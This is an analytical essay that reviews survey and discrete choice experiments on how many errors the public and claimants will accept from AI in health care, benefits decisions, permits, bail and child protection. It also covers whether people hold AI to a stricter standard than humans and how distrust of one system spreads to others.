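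Pearce and colleagues' results suggest that some of the disagreement is real. They asked one question twice, and 74% of respondents gave the same answer both times, so the responses contained some noise, but not enough to obscure everything else. Their statistical model then divided respondents into three groups. Having AI alone read the mammogram reduced utility by 2.957 in the largest group (42% of respondents) and by 0.097, which was not distinguishable from zero, in another (40%). The overall average reduction of 1.153 describes neither group well.

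The first reader may also have looked less important because it was the only feature in Clinton and colleagues' study with two levels. *Comparing Derived Importance Weights Across Attributes* discusses an argument that, when people rank options, a feature with three levels has a higher minimum importance than a feature with two.

The most surprising result is that, according to the average scores, patients preferred a 20% error rate with a human second reader (−0.930 + 0.901 = −0.029) to a 5% error rate without one (0.860 − 1.650 = −0.790). They may well have assumed that the second reader would catch most of the errors, so this result doesn't show that they tolerate a 20% error rate.

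Anchoring could also have affected the results, because people get an idea of what is normal from the error rates they are shown. Raising the rate from 5% to 10% lowered preference by 0.79, and raising it from 10% to 20% lowered it by 1.00, although the second step is twice as large in percentage points. Patients seem to have reacted partly to the doubling. If the options had been 1%, 2% and 4%, they might have reacted about as strongly, and 5% would have looked very bad rather than good.

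Clinton and colleagues conclude that patients find AI acceptable for assessing retinal images. The ranking supports only the weaker claim that the choice between a human and an AI reader mattered less than the error rate and the check. It can't establish acceptance, because everyone had to put something first, even people who would have refused every option. Of the 88 people who left comments, a consistent minority thought humans should make decisions about humans. Perhaps the most common comment was that AI should assist while a person decides.

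The respondents also selected themselves. The newsletter has 82,000 subscribers, but only 374 people began the survey, and fewer than half of them finished it. The task was online only, and 72% of those who finished already knew what AI was. People who are comfortable with computers may be more relaxed than the average patient about an AI reading their scans, although in this sample those who said they knew most about AI were the least keen on an AI checker.

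### What 28 experiments on health AI found

Like Clinton and colleagues, other researchers have often found that errors matter a lot. *Preferences for AI-Enabled Health Care Technologies* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 28 discrete choice experiments with patients, clinicians and the public. Effectiveness, which includes diagnostic accuracy, ranked first in 17 of 30 settings. The main exception was decision-support software, where ease-of-use features ranked first in four of seven settings.

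The count of 17 is a rough measure of agreement. Four of the 17 settings come from a single study, which would exaggerate the agreement. However, six of the 28 experiments did not include effectiveness as a feature, so it could not have come first in them, which would understate the agreement.

Zhang and colleagues also seem to have misclassified at least one experiment. They list effectiveness as the top feature in Pearce and colleagues' study, but the AI's role ranks higher by the formula above. The AI's accuracy ranged from better than 75% of radiologists to better than all of them. At 0.022 per percentage point, that 25-point difference gives a range of 0.55, about half the range of 1.153 for the AI's role.

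This ordering depends on the levels that Pearce and colleagues chose. If their least accurate AI had been better than only half of radiologists, and the score per point had stayed the same, accuracy would have had a range of 1.10 and mattered almost as much as the AI's role. Zhang and colleagues make the same point about a Chinese experiment in which accuracy ranged from 60% to 100% but the wait for a diagnosis ranged only from 0 to 30 minutes. Almost anyone given those options would care more about accuracy. A claim that accuracy is "the most important factor" therefore means little unless readers know the range of options people were shown.

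All 28 experiments used hypothetical choices, and none compared them with what people later did. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work in which discrete choice experiments correctly predicted more than 93% of choices. That accuracy may not carry over to AI agents, because most people have some experience of choosing between, say, a cheap treatment and an effective one, but hardly any of choosing between an agent and an official. Only one experiment tested whether some respondents answered more randomly than others, so some apparent differences in preference may just be noise.

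### Deliberation after information

Surveys often ask people for an opinion about a system they have only just heard of. Deliberation gives them time to learn and argue first, which may change what they want. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* contrasts a conjoint survey in dermatology, where explainability had an importance of 26.6% and accuracy 20.6%, with a British study that used citizens' juries, small groups that hear evidence before deciding. For health care, 86–92% of the jurors chose a more accurate system over a more explainable one. The two studies also differed in other ways, so deliberation may not explain the different results.

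Nesta, a British innovation foundation, has applied the approach to Magic Notes, a tool made by the company Beam that transcribes social workers' meetings and drafts summaries. A social worker corrects each summary before it goes into the case file. Nesta's *How does the public feel about social workers using AI?* reports on 18 workshops about the tool in September and October 2025. Of the 137 participants, 101 broadly reflected the UK public and 36 were receiving social care.

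Each workshop lasted about three and a half hours. Participants first answered questions about their attitudes and watched videos on AI in general. They then learned how social care works and what Magic Notes does, and took a quiz. In half of the sessions, they also questioned an expert. After discussing benefits, risks and safeguards in small groups, they voted individually.

Among the general public, 83% ended up positive about social workers using the tool, and 72% were comfortable with its level of risk. The biggest worry was inaccuracy, which concerned 47%. In discussions, people explained that they expected the tool to mishear strong accents and doubted that busy staff would correct it. If social workers are so overworked that they need the tool, one participant asked, "are they actually going to check the notes?" When asked to choose up to three safeguards, 89% included human oversight.

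The share of participants who trusted public bodies to use AI responsibly rose from 46% to 58% during the workshops. There was no comparison group, so it is hard to know how much of the rise came from the information and how much from being paid to spend a pleasant afternoon with friendly facilitators. The participants may also have been more trusting than most people to begin with, as the figure in a national poll for Nesta was 40% (Horton, 2025, *Public trust in AI for public services remains low, survey warns*).

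The larger problem is the source of the information. An independent expert assessed the tool, but relied mostly on councils' self-reported surveys and interviews and on tests by Beam's own engineers. Beam and an AI expert also reviewed the video scripts. A developer's account of its own accuracy is not the best basis for informed opinion.

Nesta's ratings also don't include a highest acceptable error rate. They show the conditions under which people would accept a tool, and for Magic Notes the main condition was that a person checks its work. Nesta says Beam would need a new assessment if it removed that check or let the tool recommend or decide who is eligible for care. An agent that settled care claims alone would decide eligibility without that check, so the 83% approval doesn't apply to it.

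## How much error do people accept, and is AI held to a stricter standard than humans?

Two European studies asked people for the highest error rate they would accept from an AI system, and the average answers were between 5% and 7%. This limit is strict, since the X-ray system in one of the studies and the clinicians who do the same job both make about twice as many errors. The evidence is less clear on whether people allow humans more errors than AI, because one study found a large gap and the other found hardly any.

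### Two studies that disagree

When a Copenhagen hospital began using AI to look for osteoarthritis in knee X-rays, the system misclassified the first patient. The hospital was using the AI's result to decide where patients went next, and a specialist read the X-ray only later. The team was surprised by how skeptical this one mistake made them. At a morning conference in February 2022, Lenskjold and colleagues asked the department's staff what error rate they would accept from human readers of such X-rays, and then from AI. On average, staff would accept 11.3% from humans and 6.8% from AI.

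The gap depends partly on excluding a participant who would have accepted an 80% error rate from AI and 30% from humans. Including that participant narrows the gap from 4.5 percentage points to 3.3. A rough recalculation from the published figures suggests that the narrower gap would not be statistically significant at the 5% level.

Rebitschek and colleagues surveyed a representative sample of 3,086 people in Germany. Half, chosen at random, judged computer programs, and the rest judged human experts, such as personnel managers. The tasks were picking suitable job applicants, predicting whether offenders would commit another crime, and judging whether people live healthily. On average, respondents thought about one in four algorithmic decisions was wrong, but would accept only error rates 14 to 21 percentage points lower than their estimates. Those asked about human experts gave much the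 same answers.

| | Lenskjold and colleagues | Rebitschek and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 44 staff of one radiology department | 3,086 people across Germany |
| Whom each person judged | Humans, then AI | Either experts or algorithms |
| Error rate accepted from AI | 6.8% | 5–7% |
| Error rate accepted from humans | 11.3% | About the same as from AI |

The German respondents accepted slightly fewer errors from algorithms than from personnel managers in choosing job applicants, but this difference explained less than 1% of the variation in their answers. Age made more difference. People over 29 would accept one or two more errors per 100 from humans than from algorithms, while younger people would accept about four more from algorithms. The average difference was close to zero, but some people were stricter with AI and others were more lenient.

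### Explaining the disagreement

The two studies nearly agree on the error rate people accept from AI, but the Copenhagen staff were more lenient with humans. One likely reason is that many of them were judging themselves or their colleagues. They also knew the work, and some may have given the error rate they were used to, since 11.3% is close to human readers' actual rate on these X-rays. Lenskjold and colleagues suggest that people forgive a colleague more readily because of built-up goodwill, which AI, "the asocial guy in the room", lacks.

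The way the researchers asked may matter as much. Someone who has just said 10% for her colleagues will almost inevitably compare the two when asked the same question about AI, and can then express any belief that software should be more reliable than people. German respondents who judged only computer programs had no such prompt. The German survey was large enough to detect differences of one or two points, so it would probably have picked up a gap as large as Copenhagen's. The double standard may therefore appear mainly when people compare humans and AI directly. Nobody has tested this by varying the design within one of these studies, but it fits both results.

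People sometimes judge a public service decision on its own and sometimes compare AI agents with human staff. A claimant who receives a letter refusing her rent support is judging one decision, whether a person or an agent made it. But if a newspaper reports that an agent has replaced her council's caseworkers, its readers will compare the two and may expect more of the agent.

Differences in stakes probably explain less. A wrong prediction about an offender can do far more damage than a wrong reading of an arthritic knee, yet people accepted almost the same error rate from AI in both cases. Stakes do affect how much people say they care about accuracy. Besanson and Todeschini (2026), in *Accuracy Standards for AI at Work vs. Personal Life*, asked 170 people how important accuracy was in the AI tools they used. 67% said it was very or extremely important at work, compared with 33% in their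 personal lives. The survey didn't define "accuracy" or include a question about acceptable error rates, so it can't show how many errors people would accept.

A much larger American experiment helps separate two possible meanings of "a stricter standard". In *Public attitudes on performance for algorithmic and human decision-makers*, Bansak and Paulson (2024) had about 9,000 people choose between pairs of decision-makers that either granted bank loans or decided whether to jail defendants before trial. Some respondents saw two humans, some two algorithms, and some one of each, along with each decision-maker's error rates.

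Respondents had much the same priorities whether they were judging humans or algorithms, so in that sense they didn't hold AI to a stricter standard. But on average they preferred a human to an algorithm that performed equally well, although this preference varied a lot between people. An algorithm would therefore have to perform better than a human to be equally popular on average. In the bail scenario, each additional percentage point on the crime rate among released defendants lowered a decision-maker's chance of being chosen by 1.1 points. If, hypothetically, being an algorithm lowered that chance by 5.5 points, an algorithm would need a crime rate five points lower than a judge's to be chosen as often.

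The experiment is better evidence about agents acting alone than a study of advisory AI would be, because its algorithms made the decisions. But each decision was a single judgement rather than a series of steps.

### The reasons people give

Surveys like these don't show why someone forgives a doctor but not a machine. Viberg Johansson, Dembrower and colleagues (2024), in *Women's perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography*, interviewed 16 women at a Swedish hospital that was testing AI as an additional reader of mammograms. The women were much more willing to accept a missed cancer from a radiologist than from AI. Like the Copenhagen staff, they were comparing the two directly, because the interviewer asked whether it would be different if an AI rather than a doctor missed the signs.

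Their main reason was that humans naturally make mistakes. Most of them expected technology in health care to work without errors, and asked why a hospital would introduce it otherwise. Some said they would feel disappointed or cheated if AI made a mistake. A few disagreed, pointing out that neither humans nor AI can be right every time.

It's hard to justify a lower error limit for AI by saying that humans are bound to make mistakes, because a missed cancer is just as dangerous whoever misses it. If AI misses fewer cancers, insisting on perfection would lead to more deaths. The women's question about why a hospital would introduce imperfect technology is more reasonable. Anyone who wants to replace a service that works tolerably well should have to show that the replacement is better, which is a reason to demand fewer errors than humans make, but not to demand none. Many of the women took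 roughly this view, and said they would accept AI if it found more cancers than radiologists do.

Two of the women said that AI's errors could be systematic, whereas one radiologist who misses a few cancers in a day does limited damage. That seems to me the best reason for strictness, but a single maximum error rate doesn't show whether errors are scattered or repeated.

Sixteen interviews can't show how common these views are. The researchers invited 63 women, and most of those who agreed to take part trusted health care a great deal. People with less trust might judge AI or doctors more harshly.

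### Which errors people mind more

The Swedish women clearly preferred false alarms to missed cancers and wanted the hospital to make the AI highly sensitive. They considered an unnecessary follow-up appointment a minor inconvenience by comparison. The same preference would be a mistake for benefits, where a false alarm can stop someone's rent money. A benefit office that wanted the same trade-off would have to respond to a flag by phoning the claimant instead of suspending payments.

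In Germany, whether respondents tolerated false alarms more than misses depended on the task. They were more willing to wrongly label someone a risk than to miss a reoffender. When a program judged how healthily people lived, they minded false accusations of unhealthy living more than missed cases. In credit scoring, they accepted more false alarms than misses. Rebitschek and colleagues find the credit scoring result puzzling, since about 98% of people in Germany pay their debts and could only be harmed by a false alarm.

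Some respondents may not have realised how many false alarms they were accepting. On average, they would let a credit agency wrongly flag about 6% of people who pay their debts. Among 1,000 people, only 21 fail to pay. An agency that met the respondents' average limits would correctly flag 20 of the 21 and wrongly flag 58 of the other 979. About 74% of its flags would be wrong, even though the 6% limit seems strict. If researchers had asked what share of flags could be wrong, respondents might well have given a much lower figure.

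Americans seem to care a lot about wrongful refusals. In Bansak and Paulson's loan scenario, one more default per 100 lowered a decision-maker's chance of being chosen by 4.3 percentage points. This was the largest effect of any single measure, but the experiment listed wrongful refusals separately for white and minority applicants. Refusing one more creditworthy applicant per 100 in each group lowered the chance by 6.2 points in total. The pattern was similar for bail, where the drops were 1.1 points for crimes and 1.4 for wrongful detention. If people feel the same way about food assistance, they give false denials more weight than the 2025 SNAP law, whose penalties don't count them.

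Respondents gave less weight to whether errors fell equally on both groups. For bail, they valued removing a 20-point gap in wrongful detention between white and minority defendants only as much as cutting both rates by three points. This probably understates their concern, because the profiles didn't display the gap and respondents had to work it out themselves. In *Public perception of accuracy-fairness trade-offs in algorithmic decisions in the United States*, Mourali, Novakowski and colleagues (2025) similarly found that support for algorithms designed to affect different groups equally fell sharply as those algorithms became less accurate than the alternative.

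### What makes people more willing to accept AI

Better performance makes people more willing to accept AI, but how much more depends on the starting point. Bracic and colleagues asked 3,000 US adults to imagine having a rash that a medical AI would initially diagnose from a photograph, and to choose between pairs of visits. AI that was better than a specialist raised the chance of choosing a visit by 32.5 percentage points, while having a clinician present raised it by 18.4. Bracic and colleagues conclude that performance was the most important factor.

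However, the 32.5 points are measured against AI that is worse than a general practitioner, which few hospitals would knowingly use. Matching a general practitioner accounted for 19.1 of those points. Going from there to better than a specialist added 13.4, which is less than a clinician's presence added. If the AI is already decent, patients might value having a clinician in the room more than further improvement in the software. Approval by the US Food and Drug Administration and certification by the Mayo Clinic, a well-known hospital group, each added 11.1 points, while certification by the local hospital added 7.8.

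Every visit in the experiment involved AI, so the results can't show whether patients would choose any of them over an appointment without AI. The AI also only gave a diagnosis. Patients might care more about having a clinician there if an agent also acted on the diagnosis, for example by prescribing a cream.

Human involvement mattered much less in a British experiment on permit processing, which is closer to the routine work governments want agents to do. Horvath, James and colleagues (2023), in *Citizens' acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services*, had 2,143 people choose between systems for processing work visas and residents' parking permits. For parking, some respondents read that council staff had little discretion over who got a permit, and others that staff had a lot. The table shows how each change affected a system's chance of being chosen, in percentage points.

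| Change | Work visas | Parking, little discretion | Parking, much discretion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of decisions correct, not 80% | +8 | +7 | +4 |
| 99% of decisions correct, not 80% | +18 | +15 | +11 |
| Cost of £100, not £10 | −8 | −18 | −18 |
| Cost of £1,000, not £10 | −20 | not tested | not tested |
| No appeal | −9 | −11 | −12 |
| 75% human involvement, not none | +4 | +3 | +1 |

Accuracy and cost had the largest effects. Human involvement added four points at most, and it didn't make people noticeably more forgiving of an inaccurate algorithm. Where council staff had a lot of discretion, respondents preferred to limit human involvement to 25%. Perhaps they worried that officials would play favorites.

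These small effects don't show that people would be happy with no official at all. Even when humans had no share in the decision, respondents read that an administrator processed the application. The survey also took place in December 2019 and defined AI as a set of rules for processing data automatically, which is closer to old-fashioned automation than to an agent.

For parking permit decisions that involved a lot of discretion, removing the possibility of an appeal reduced a system's popularity about as much as raising accuracy from 80% to 99% increased it. Similarly, the ranking by patients with macular disease showed that they cared little about whether a human or an AI read their scan first but a great deal about having a second reader. People may not mind much who does the work as long as there is some way to catch or correct a mistake, though these findings don't show whether reviewers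 actually catch mistakes.

### Is AI more acceptable when it doesn't touch anyone?

People might accept a benefits agent more readily than a surgical robot because it can't directly injure anyone. *Trust and Acceptance Challenges in the Adoption of AI Applications in Health Care* (Kauttonen, Rousi and Alamäki, 2025) provides some evidence on this from a survey of 1,100 people in Finland. Each person rated five of eight possible uses of AI. Three of the eight involved physical intervention: a robot surgeon, a nursing robot, and a bioelectronic device that monitors a person's health and makes adjustments. The rest, such as an app that monitors exercise, involved none.

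The results only partly support the idea. People were most willing to trust and use the monitors for activity, nutrition and general health. But the robot surgeon ranked above the mental health and menstrual cycle monitors, neither of which involves physical intervention. Kauttonen and colleagues suggest that people may see mental health data as more sensitive than physical health data. The menstrual cycle monitor may have ranked low partly because men, who would not use one, also rated it.

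The differences between uses were small, about half a step on the answer scale, and people's general attitude to technology predicted their answers better than the type of use did. The survey also measured trust and willingness to use AI, not tolerance of errors. Its results do suggest that avoiding physical contact isn't enough to make AI acceptable. A claim for rent support can contain details of someone's earnings, debts and relationships, so people may react to a benefits agent more as they do to the mental health monitor than to an exercise app.

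### What people do when errors cost them money

People risk nothing by telling a researcher that AI should almost never be wrong. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, tested what people do when they have some money at stake. They showed 577 US adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram from a written prompt. One, three or five of the attempts failed, depending on the group.

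Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, and earned 50 cents if it drew the right diagram. For each task, a computer picked a random price, and participants paid that price only if they had bid at least as much. Their best strategy was to bid exactly what the chance was worth to them, because bidding more could make them overpay and bidding less could make them miss a good deal.

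The table's last column shows how much a participant could expect to win if the tool kept succeeding at the rate she had seen.

| Failures seen | Average bid | Expected winnings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | $0.27 | $0.45 |
| 3 in 10 | $0.24 | $0.35 |
| 5 in 10 | $0.21 | $0.25 |

People who saw more errors bid less, but the effect was small. When the tool failed five times in ten instead of once, expected winnings fell by 20 cents but the average bid fell by only 6 cents. This may be reasonable, since ten attempts are too few to establish the failure rate reliably, and participants may also have doubted their own ability to write a good prompt. Still, they were willing to pay for a tool that had failed half the time, whereas the Germans said they would accept error rates of only 5–7%.

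I don't think this shows that people are secretly tolerant of errors. Participants could bid nothing if they disliked the tool, and a failure cost them a few cents. A claimant can't opt out of the system that handles her rent support, and she could lose a month's rent. The experiment also had no human alternative, so it can't show whether people punish AI more harshly than they would a person. Earlier experiments by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, which did include one, found that people who saw an algorithm make even small errors often abandoned it for a worse human forecaster, a pattern known as algorithm aversion.

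Anthis and colleagues also expected failures on simple diagrams to put people off more than failures on complicated ones. Overall, they found no significant difference, but people who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI bid about nine cents less than everyone else when the tool had failed on the five easiest diagrams. Claimants who know little about AI may likewise be especially alarmed if an agent settles a complicated claim correctly and then misreads a simple payslip.

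### Applying these results to agents

None of these studies asked how many errors people would accept from an agent that looks up records, decides a claim and stops a payment by itself. The nearest evidence is about AI that makes a single judgement or tools that people chose to use. *Patient and Public Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence in Breast Imaging and Clinical Decision-Making* (2026) provides weak evidence that a larger role for AI need not put people off. Of 120 people surveyed, half accepted AI reading scans alongside clinicians, and nearly as many (44.5%) accepted AI-assisted triage. But the sample was small, and AI that assists with triage may still be very different from AI that acts alone.

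I suspect people would be stricter with agents than with the systems in these studies. Many people want a clinician present, a second reader or a right to appeal, and an agent acting alone removes at least the check before a decision takes effect. But cost mattered a lot in the permit experiment, and people who wait months for a decision might accept more errors to get a quick one.

Even the 5–7% figure is hard to apply to an agent, because respondents were thinking of a single judgement about each person. Errors build up over an agent's steps. With a 5% error rate at each of ten independent steps, about 40% of cases would contain at least one error. It would be better to survey people about outcomes for claimants, such as how many of 100 people entitled to rent support they would accept wrongly going without it for a month.

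## Do the people who depend on a service accept the same errors as everyone else?

Most people who answer surveys about the use of AI in benefits decisions will never lose a payment because of it, but claimants could. In two experiments by Dong and colleagues, claimants were somewhat less willing than other people to let AI handle applications. The difference was small, and a third experiment suggests that it has less to do with errors than with how much claimants value a quick decision.

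### Trading errors for speed

In February 2022, Dong and colleagues asked 987 Americans to compare a public servant with an AI program for deciding benefit applications. The public servant would take eight weeks, while the AI would be one to six weeks faster but would wrongly reject 5% to 30% more applicants. The sample matched the US population in age, sex and ethnicity, and about a fifth were claiming welfare. Half of the participants, chosen at random, rated all 36 combinations of speed and error on a 100-point scale, with higher ratings favoring the AI. The rest tried to answer as the other group would, with claimants answering as non-claimants and non-claimants as claimants.

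That September, 1,462 people in the UK took part in a similar experiment. Nearly half received Universal Credit, the main benefit for working-age people on low incomes. This time the public servant took four weeks, and the AI was up to three weeks faster but made up to 20% more false denials. In both experiments, the AI handled the application in the public servant's place, which is close to an agent acting alone. However, participants read nothing about the steps it took or the records it used.

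On average, American respondents would accept 2.4 percentage points more false denials for each week saved, and British respondents would accept 5 points. Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how long the office takes to correct a false denial. Suppose 100 people entitled to rent support apply, and an agent decides a week sooner than an official but refuses five whom the official would have approved. The other 95 save 95 weeks between them, so total waiting time falls only if the office corrects the five refusals within 19 weeks on average. At the American rate, the limit is about 41 weeks. Even if total waiting time stayed the same, the agent would spare many people a short wait by leaving a few without rent support for several months.

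Claimants rated the AI lower than non-claimants did for every combination of speed and errors, by an average of 5.9 points on a 100-point scale in the US and 5.7 in the UK. These gaps are small compared with the differences between individuals. When the AI only matched the public servant, British ratings had a standard deviation of about 29 points, so a randomly chosen non-claimant would rate the AI higher than a randomly chosen claimant only about 56% of the time. By a rough calculation from the published coefficients, the AI would have to make three or four fewer false denials per 100 applications for claimants to like it as much as non-claimants do. In the US, the gap reached 13 points when the AI was only slightly faster and slightly less accurate, which is probably the trade an office is most likely to propose.

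Claimants rated who should handle their own application, while non-claimants rated who should handle someone else's, and anyone might be more cautious about their own money. Some participants answered as if they were in the other group and read that group's version of the question, which helps to check for this. The table uses the published averages to show how much higher each group's ratings were than those of claimants judging their own applications.

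| Who answered | Whose application | US | UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-claimants | Someone else's | +5.9 | +5.7 |
| Non-claimants, answering as claimants | Their own, in imagination | +6.4 | +4.2 |
| Claimants, answering as non-claimants | Someone else's | +1.1 | +4.8 |

Non-claimants who imagined applying themselves were still four to six points more willing than real claimants, so the wording probably explains little of the gap. They also predicted claimants' answers badly, in effect assuming that claimants felt much as they did. Psychologists call this mistake false consensus. An earlier version of the research, *False Consensus Biases AI Against Vulnerable Stakeholders* (2024), covered only these two experiments.

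British non-claimants still overestimated claimants' willingness by 4.2 points, even though participants earned three pence for every prediction within five points of the other group's average, up to 60 pence on top of a £1.60 fee. Having claimed other benefits, knowing claimants or expecting to claim soon made no clear difference. British claimants predicted non-claimants' ratings to within a point. They may have understood non-claimants well, or just worried less about a stranger's application than about their own.

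### What the third experiment changes

In December 2024, Dong and colleagues ran a conjoint experiment with 800 Americans, half of them claimants. Participants chose one AI program from each of 30 pairs, knowing that public servants took 40 working days and wrongly rejected 30% of applicants. The programs were up to 50% faster and up to 50% more likely to reject someone wrongly, so the worst program wrongly rejected 45% of applicants.

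This experiment shows what claimants want from an AI program if they have to have one. Because every option was an AI program, it can't show whether claimants are more averse to AI than other people, the main finding of the first two experiments. The table gives the average marginal component effect of some of the changes, in percentage points.

| Change from the public servants' performance | Claimants | Non-claimants |
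|---|---|---|
| 36 working days, not 40 | +1 | +6 |
| 20 working days, not 40 | +11 | +19 |
| 33% false denials, not 30% | −12 | −11 |
| 45% false denials, not 30% | −58 | −64 |

Claimants here gave errors about 9% less weight than non-claimants did, although the first two experiments might suggest that claimants mind errors more. The larger difference was in speed, to which claimants gave only half as much weight. They would have accepted roughly three more false denials per 100 in exchange for halving the wait, while non-claimants would have accepted four or five. Careless answering can't explain this pattern, because it would have reduced the weights on errors and speed by about the same proportion.

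It seems odd that people who depend on the money care less about how soon it comes. One possible reason is that many claimants in the sample were presumably already receiving benefits. A faster first decision would not help them, but a wrong decision could still stop their payments. First-time applicants with rent due might care much more about speed, but none of the three experiments separated them from existing recipients. Dong and colleagues suggest that claimants may also care about something the programs' descriptions left out.

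The third experiment also weakens the claim that claimants understand non-claimants better than non-claimants understand them. Non-claimants overestimated how much claimants cared about speed by 8.2 points and about accuracy by 4.9 points. But claimants were worse judges on accuracy, underestimating how much it mattered to non-claimants by 8.0 points.

The figure of 2.4 points per week also looks doubtful and is better treated as an upper estimate. In the third experiment, people would accept about 0.2% more false denials for each 1% cut in the wait. One week is 12.5% of the 40-working-day wait, so they would accept about 2.5% more false denials to save a week. That is close to the figure from the first experiment, where the wait was also eight weeks. But in the third experiment the 2.5% is explicitly relative, so it only raises the rate from 30% to 30.75%. If Americans in the first experiment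 also took "5% more" to be a relative increase, and pictured officials making about as many errors, they were accepting less than one extra false denial per 100 for each week saved. The two experiments used different kinds of question, so the match may be a coincidence.

Governments usually promote AI for its speed, which claimants seem to value less than other people do. *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories* (2026) finds that US agencies justify their AI systems mostly by efficiency, and that only a few inventory entries mention fairness. The entries that mention the public at all usually present faster processing as the benefit to people.

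### What else matters to people who use a service

Dong and colleagues recruited all their participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take surveys, so they probably missed claimants who struggle with computers. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025) is a useful check because it surveyed 3,513 UK residents from a randomly recruited panel, 222 of them by telephone. Among people on low incomes, 68% were uncomfortable with AI making decisions that affect their lives, compared with 63% of the public as a whole. People on low incomes also saw less benefit relative to their concerns after the researchers accounted for age, education and digital skills. Having a low income isn't the same as claiming benefits, but the direction and modest size of the difference fit the first two experiments.

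The survey also recorded concerns that Dong and colleagues' descriptions may have left out. Asked about AI that assesses eligibility for benefits, 60% of respondents worried that staff would rely on it over their own judgement, and 60% that it would fail to account for individual differences. Overall, 59% found this use concerning, as did 71% of Black respondents, although there were only 198 of them.

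Meers, Leishman and colleagues (2026), in *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools*, surveyed 1,102 carers in England about the use of these tools in social care needs assessments. Half cared for someone who had had an assessment, and a tenth had had one themselves. Each carer read about an assessment of a man or woman called Alex, in which the social worker either typed notes, used an AI summary after checking it, or used one without checking it. The table shows the percentage of carers who agreed with each statement minus the percentage who disagreed.

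| The process… | Typed notes | AI summary, checked | AI summary, unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| gave enough information for a fair decision | 39 | 43 | −14 |
| was transparent | 35 | 41 | −20 |
| respected Alex's privacy | 53 | 15 | −3 |
| treated Alex as a person, not just a case | 53 | 27 | −17 |

With checking, carers considered the AI summary about as good as typed notes for reaching a fair decision, but they still objected to it over privacy and because it treated Alex as a case. An office that measured only speed and accuracy would miss these objections. The tool in this experiment only writes notes, so carers might object more to an agent that also decided what care Alex would get. Meers and colleagues surveyed only carers, so the results can't show whether people close to the service are stricter than the rest of the public.

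The evidence on appeals is harder to interpret. Dong and colleagues told some of their British participants that a claimant could appeal to a public servant. These participants believed it, but it made no significant difference to their ratings. Yet 65% of people in the Ada Lovelace Institute's survey said that a way to appeal would make them more comfortable with AI, and removing appeals made permit systems clearly less popular in the experiment by Horvath and colleagues. Participants in the permit experiment compared systems with and without an appeal, whereas Dong's participants read about the appeal in every scenario or in none, and probably stopped noticing it. An appeal may also be little comfort to a claimant whose payments have already stopped. The null result therefore shows only that mentioning an appeal does little to make people tolerate errors, not that they are indifferent to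 redress.

### Child protection, where the errors fall on different people

A false denial and a long wait both harm the claimant. In child protection, failing to intervene can harm a child, while investigating without cause harms a family. A British experiment will measure how people weigh these two errors against each other, but its results aren't out. Its registry entry, *Public Attitudes Towards AI in Children's Social Care* (2025), lists no data or papers.

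*Determinants of Citizen Acceptability of Predictive Tools in Children's Social Care* (Bogiatzis-Gibbons, 2025) sets out a study design in which about 2,200 adults choose between pairs of programs that help social workers screen reports about children. Participants learn that, of every 100 children referred, social workers working without a program wrongly close the cases of ten who are at risk and wrongly pursue the cases of ten who are safe. Each program reduces each kind of error by between zero and ten. The programs also differ in how open they are to scrutiny and in whether they only make recommendations or make preliminary decisions that stand unless the social worker overrides them. Bogiatzis-Gibbons plans to use the choices to estimate how many wrongful investigations people would accept to protect one more child, how many errors of either kind they would accept for more transparency,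 and how much individuals differ.

The preliminary decision is the closest this experiment comes to an agent, and a social worker still sees every case. No program makes more errors than social workers do, so the results will show which improvements people prefer, not whether they would accept a program that was worse in some respect. The participants are members of the public asked to imagine working for a council. Parents who have been through a mistaken investigation may well answer differently, and judging by Dong's non-claimants, other people probably won't predict those parents' answers very well.

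### How distrust spreads from one failure

People who reject a government's AI also tend to lose trust in the government. Dong and colleagues asked British participants whether replacing some public servants with the AI program would raise or lower their trust, for each combination of speed and errors. Aversion to the AI correlated strongly with loss of trust (0.77 among claimants and 0.84 among non-claimants). Errors were more strongly linked to lost trust than slowness was. Participants answered the two questions one after the other on similar scales, so some of the correlation may just reflect a wish to be consistent.

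*Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) provides more direct evidence from 13 experiments with 3,724 people. In one, participants read a news story about Tammy Dobbs, an Arkansas woman with cerebral palsy whose weekly hours of home care were cut from 56 to 32. Some read that an algorithm had made the decision, which was true, and others that a person had. They then rated how likely an algorithm, or a person, was to make similar mistakes in Kentucky. The average rating, on a scale from 1 to 7, was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person. Technology experts showed the same pattern in another experiment, so ignorance of computers doesn't seem to be the cause.

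Longoni and colleagues explain the difference by suggesting that people think algorithms are all alike. To test this, they told some participants that states hire different contractors and that their algorithms have little in common. The rating for the second algorithm fell from 5.28 to 4.64, close to the 4.45 for a person. Telling participants that a human would make the final decision also removed the difference.

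Distrust like this can cost people money. Participants read about a failure in disability benefits. If an algorithm had been at fault and their own state used one too, they were less willing to apply for those benefits there. Parents gave similar answers about cash assistance for families. People who don't apply for this reason lose as much as those who are wrongly refused, but no error rate includes them because they never applied.

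The experiments don't establish how much of this reluctance the failure itself caused, because every participant read about a failure. Longoni and colleagues estimated that expecting the second algorithm to fail accounted for only 25% to 30% of the difference in reluctance between the algorithm and the person. The same was true of trust in a police department that monitored child abuse. Trust averaged 2.52 out of 7 when the department used an algorithm and 4.02 when a person did the job. Many participants may have disliked the idea of an algorithm in these roles, whatever had happened elsewhere.

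Longoni and colleagues call the spread of distrust perhaps unwarranted because agencies mostly use different systems, but agencies increasingly share them. Nevada and West Virginia bought the same risk-scoring product for food assistance, and agents built on the same underlying model can share its faults. When two offices use the same system, a claimant in one is right to worry about a failure in the other.

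### Whose tolerance should count?

Suppose an agent would shorten the wait for rent support by a week but wrongly refuse two more entitled people in every 100. If most taxpayers approve and most claimants don't, the office has to decide whose opinion matters.

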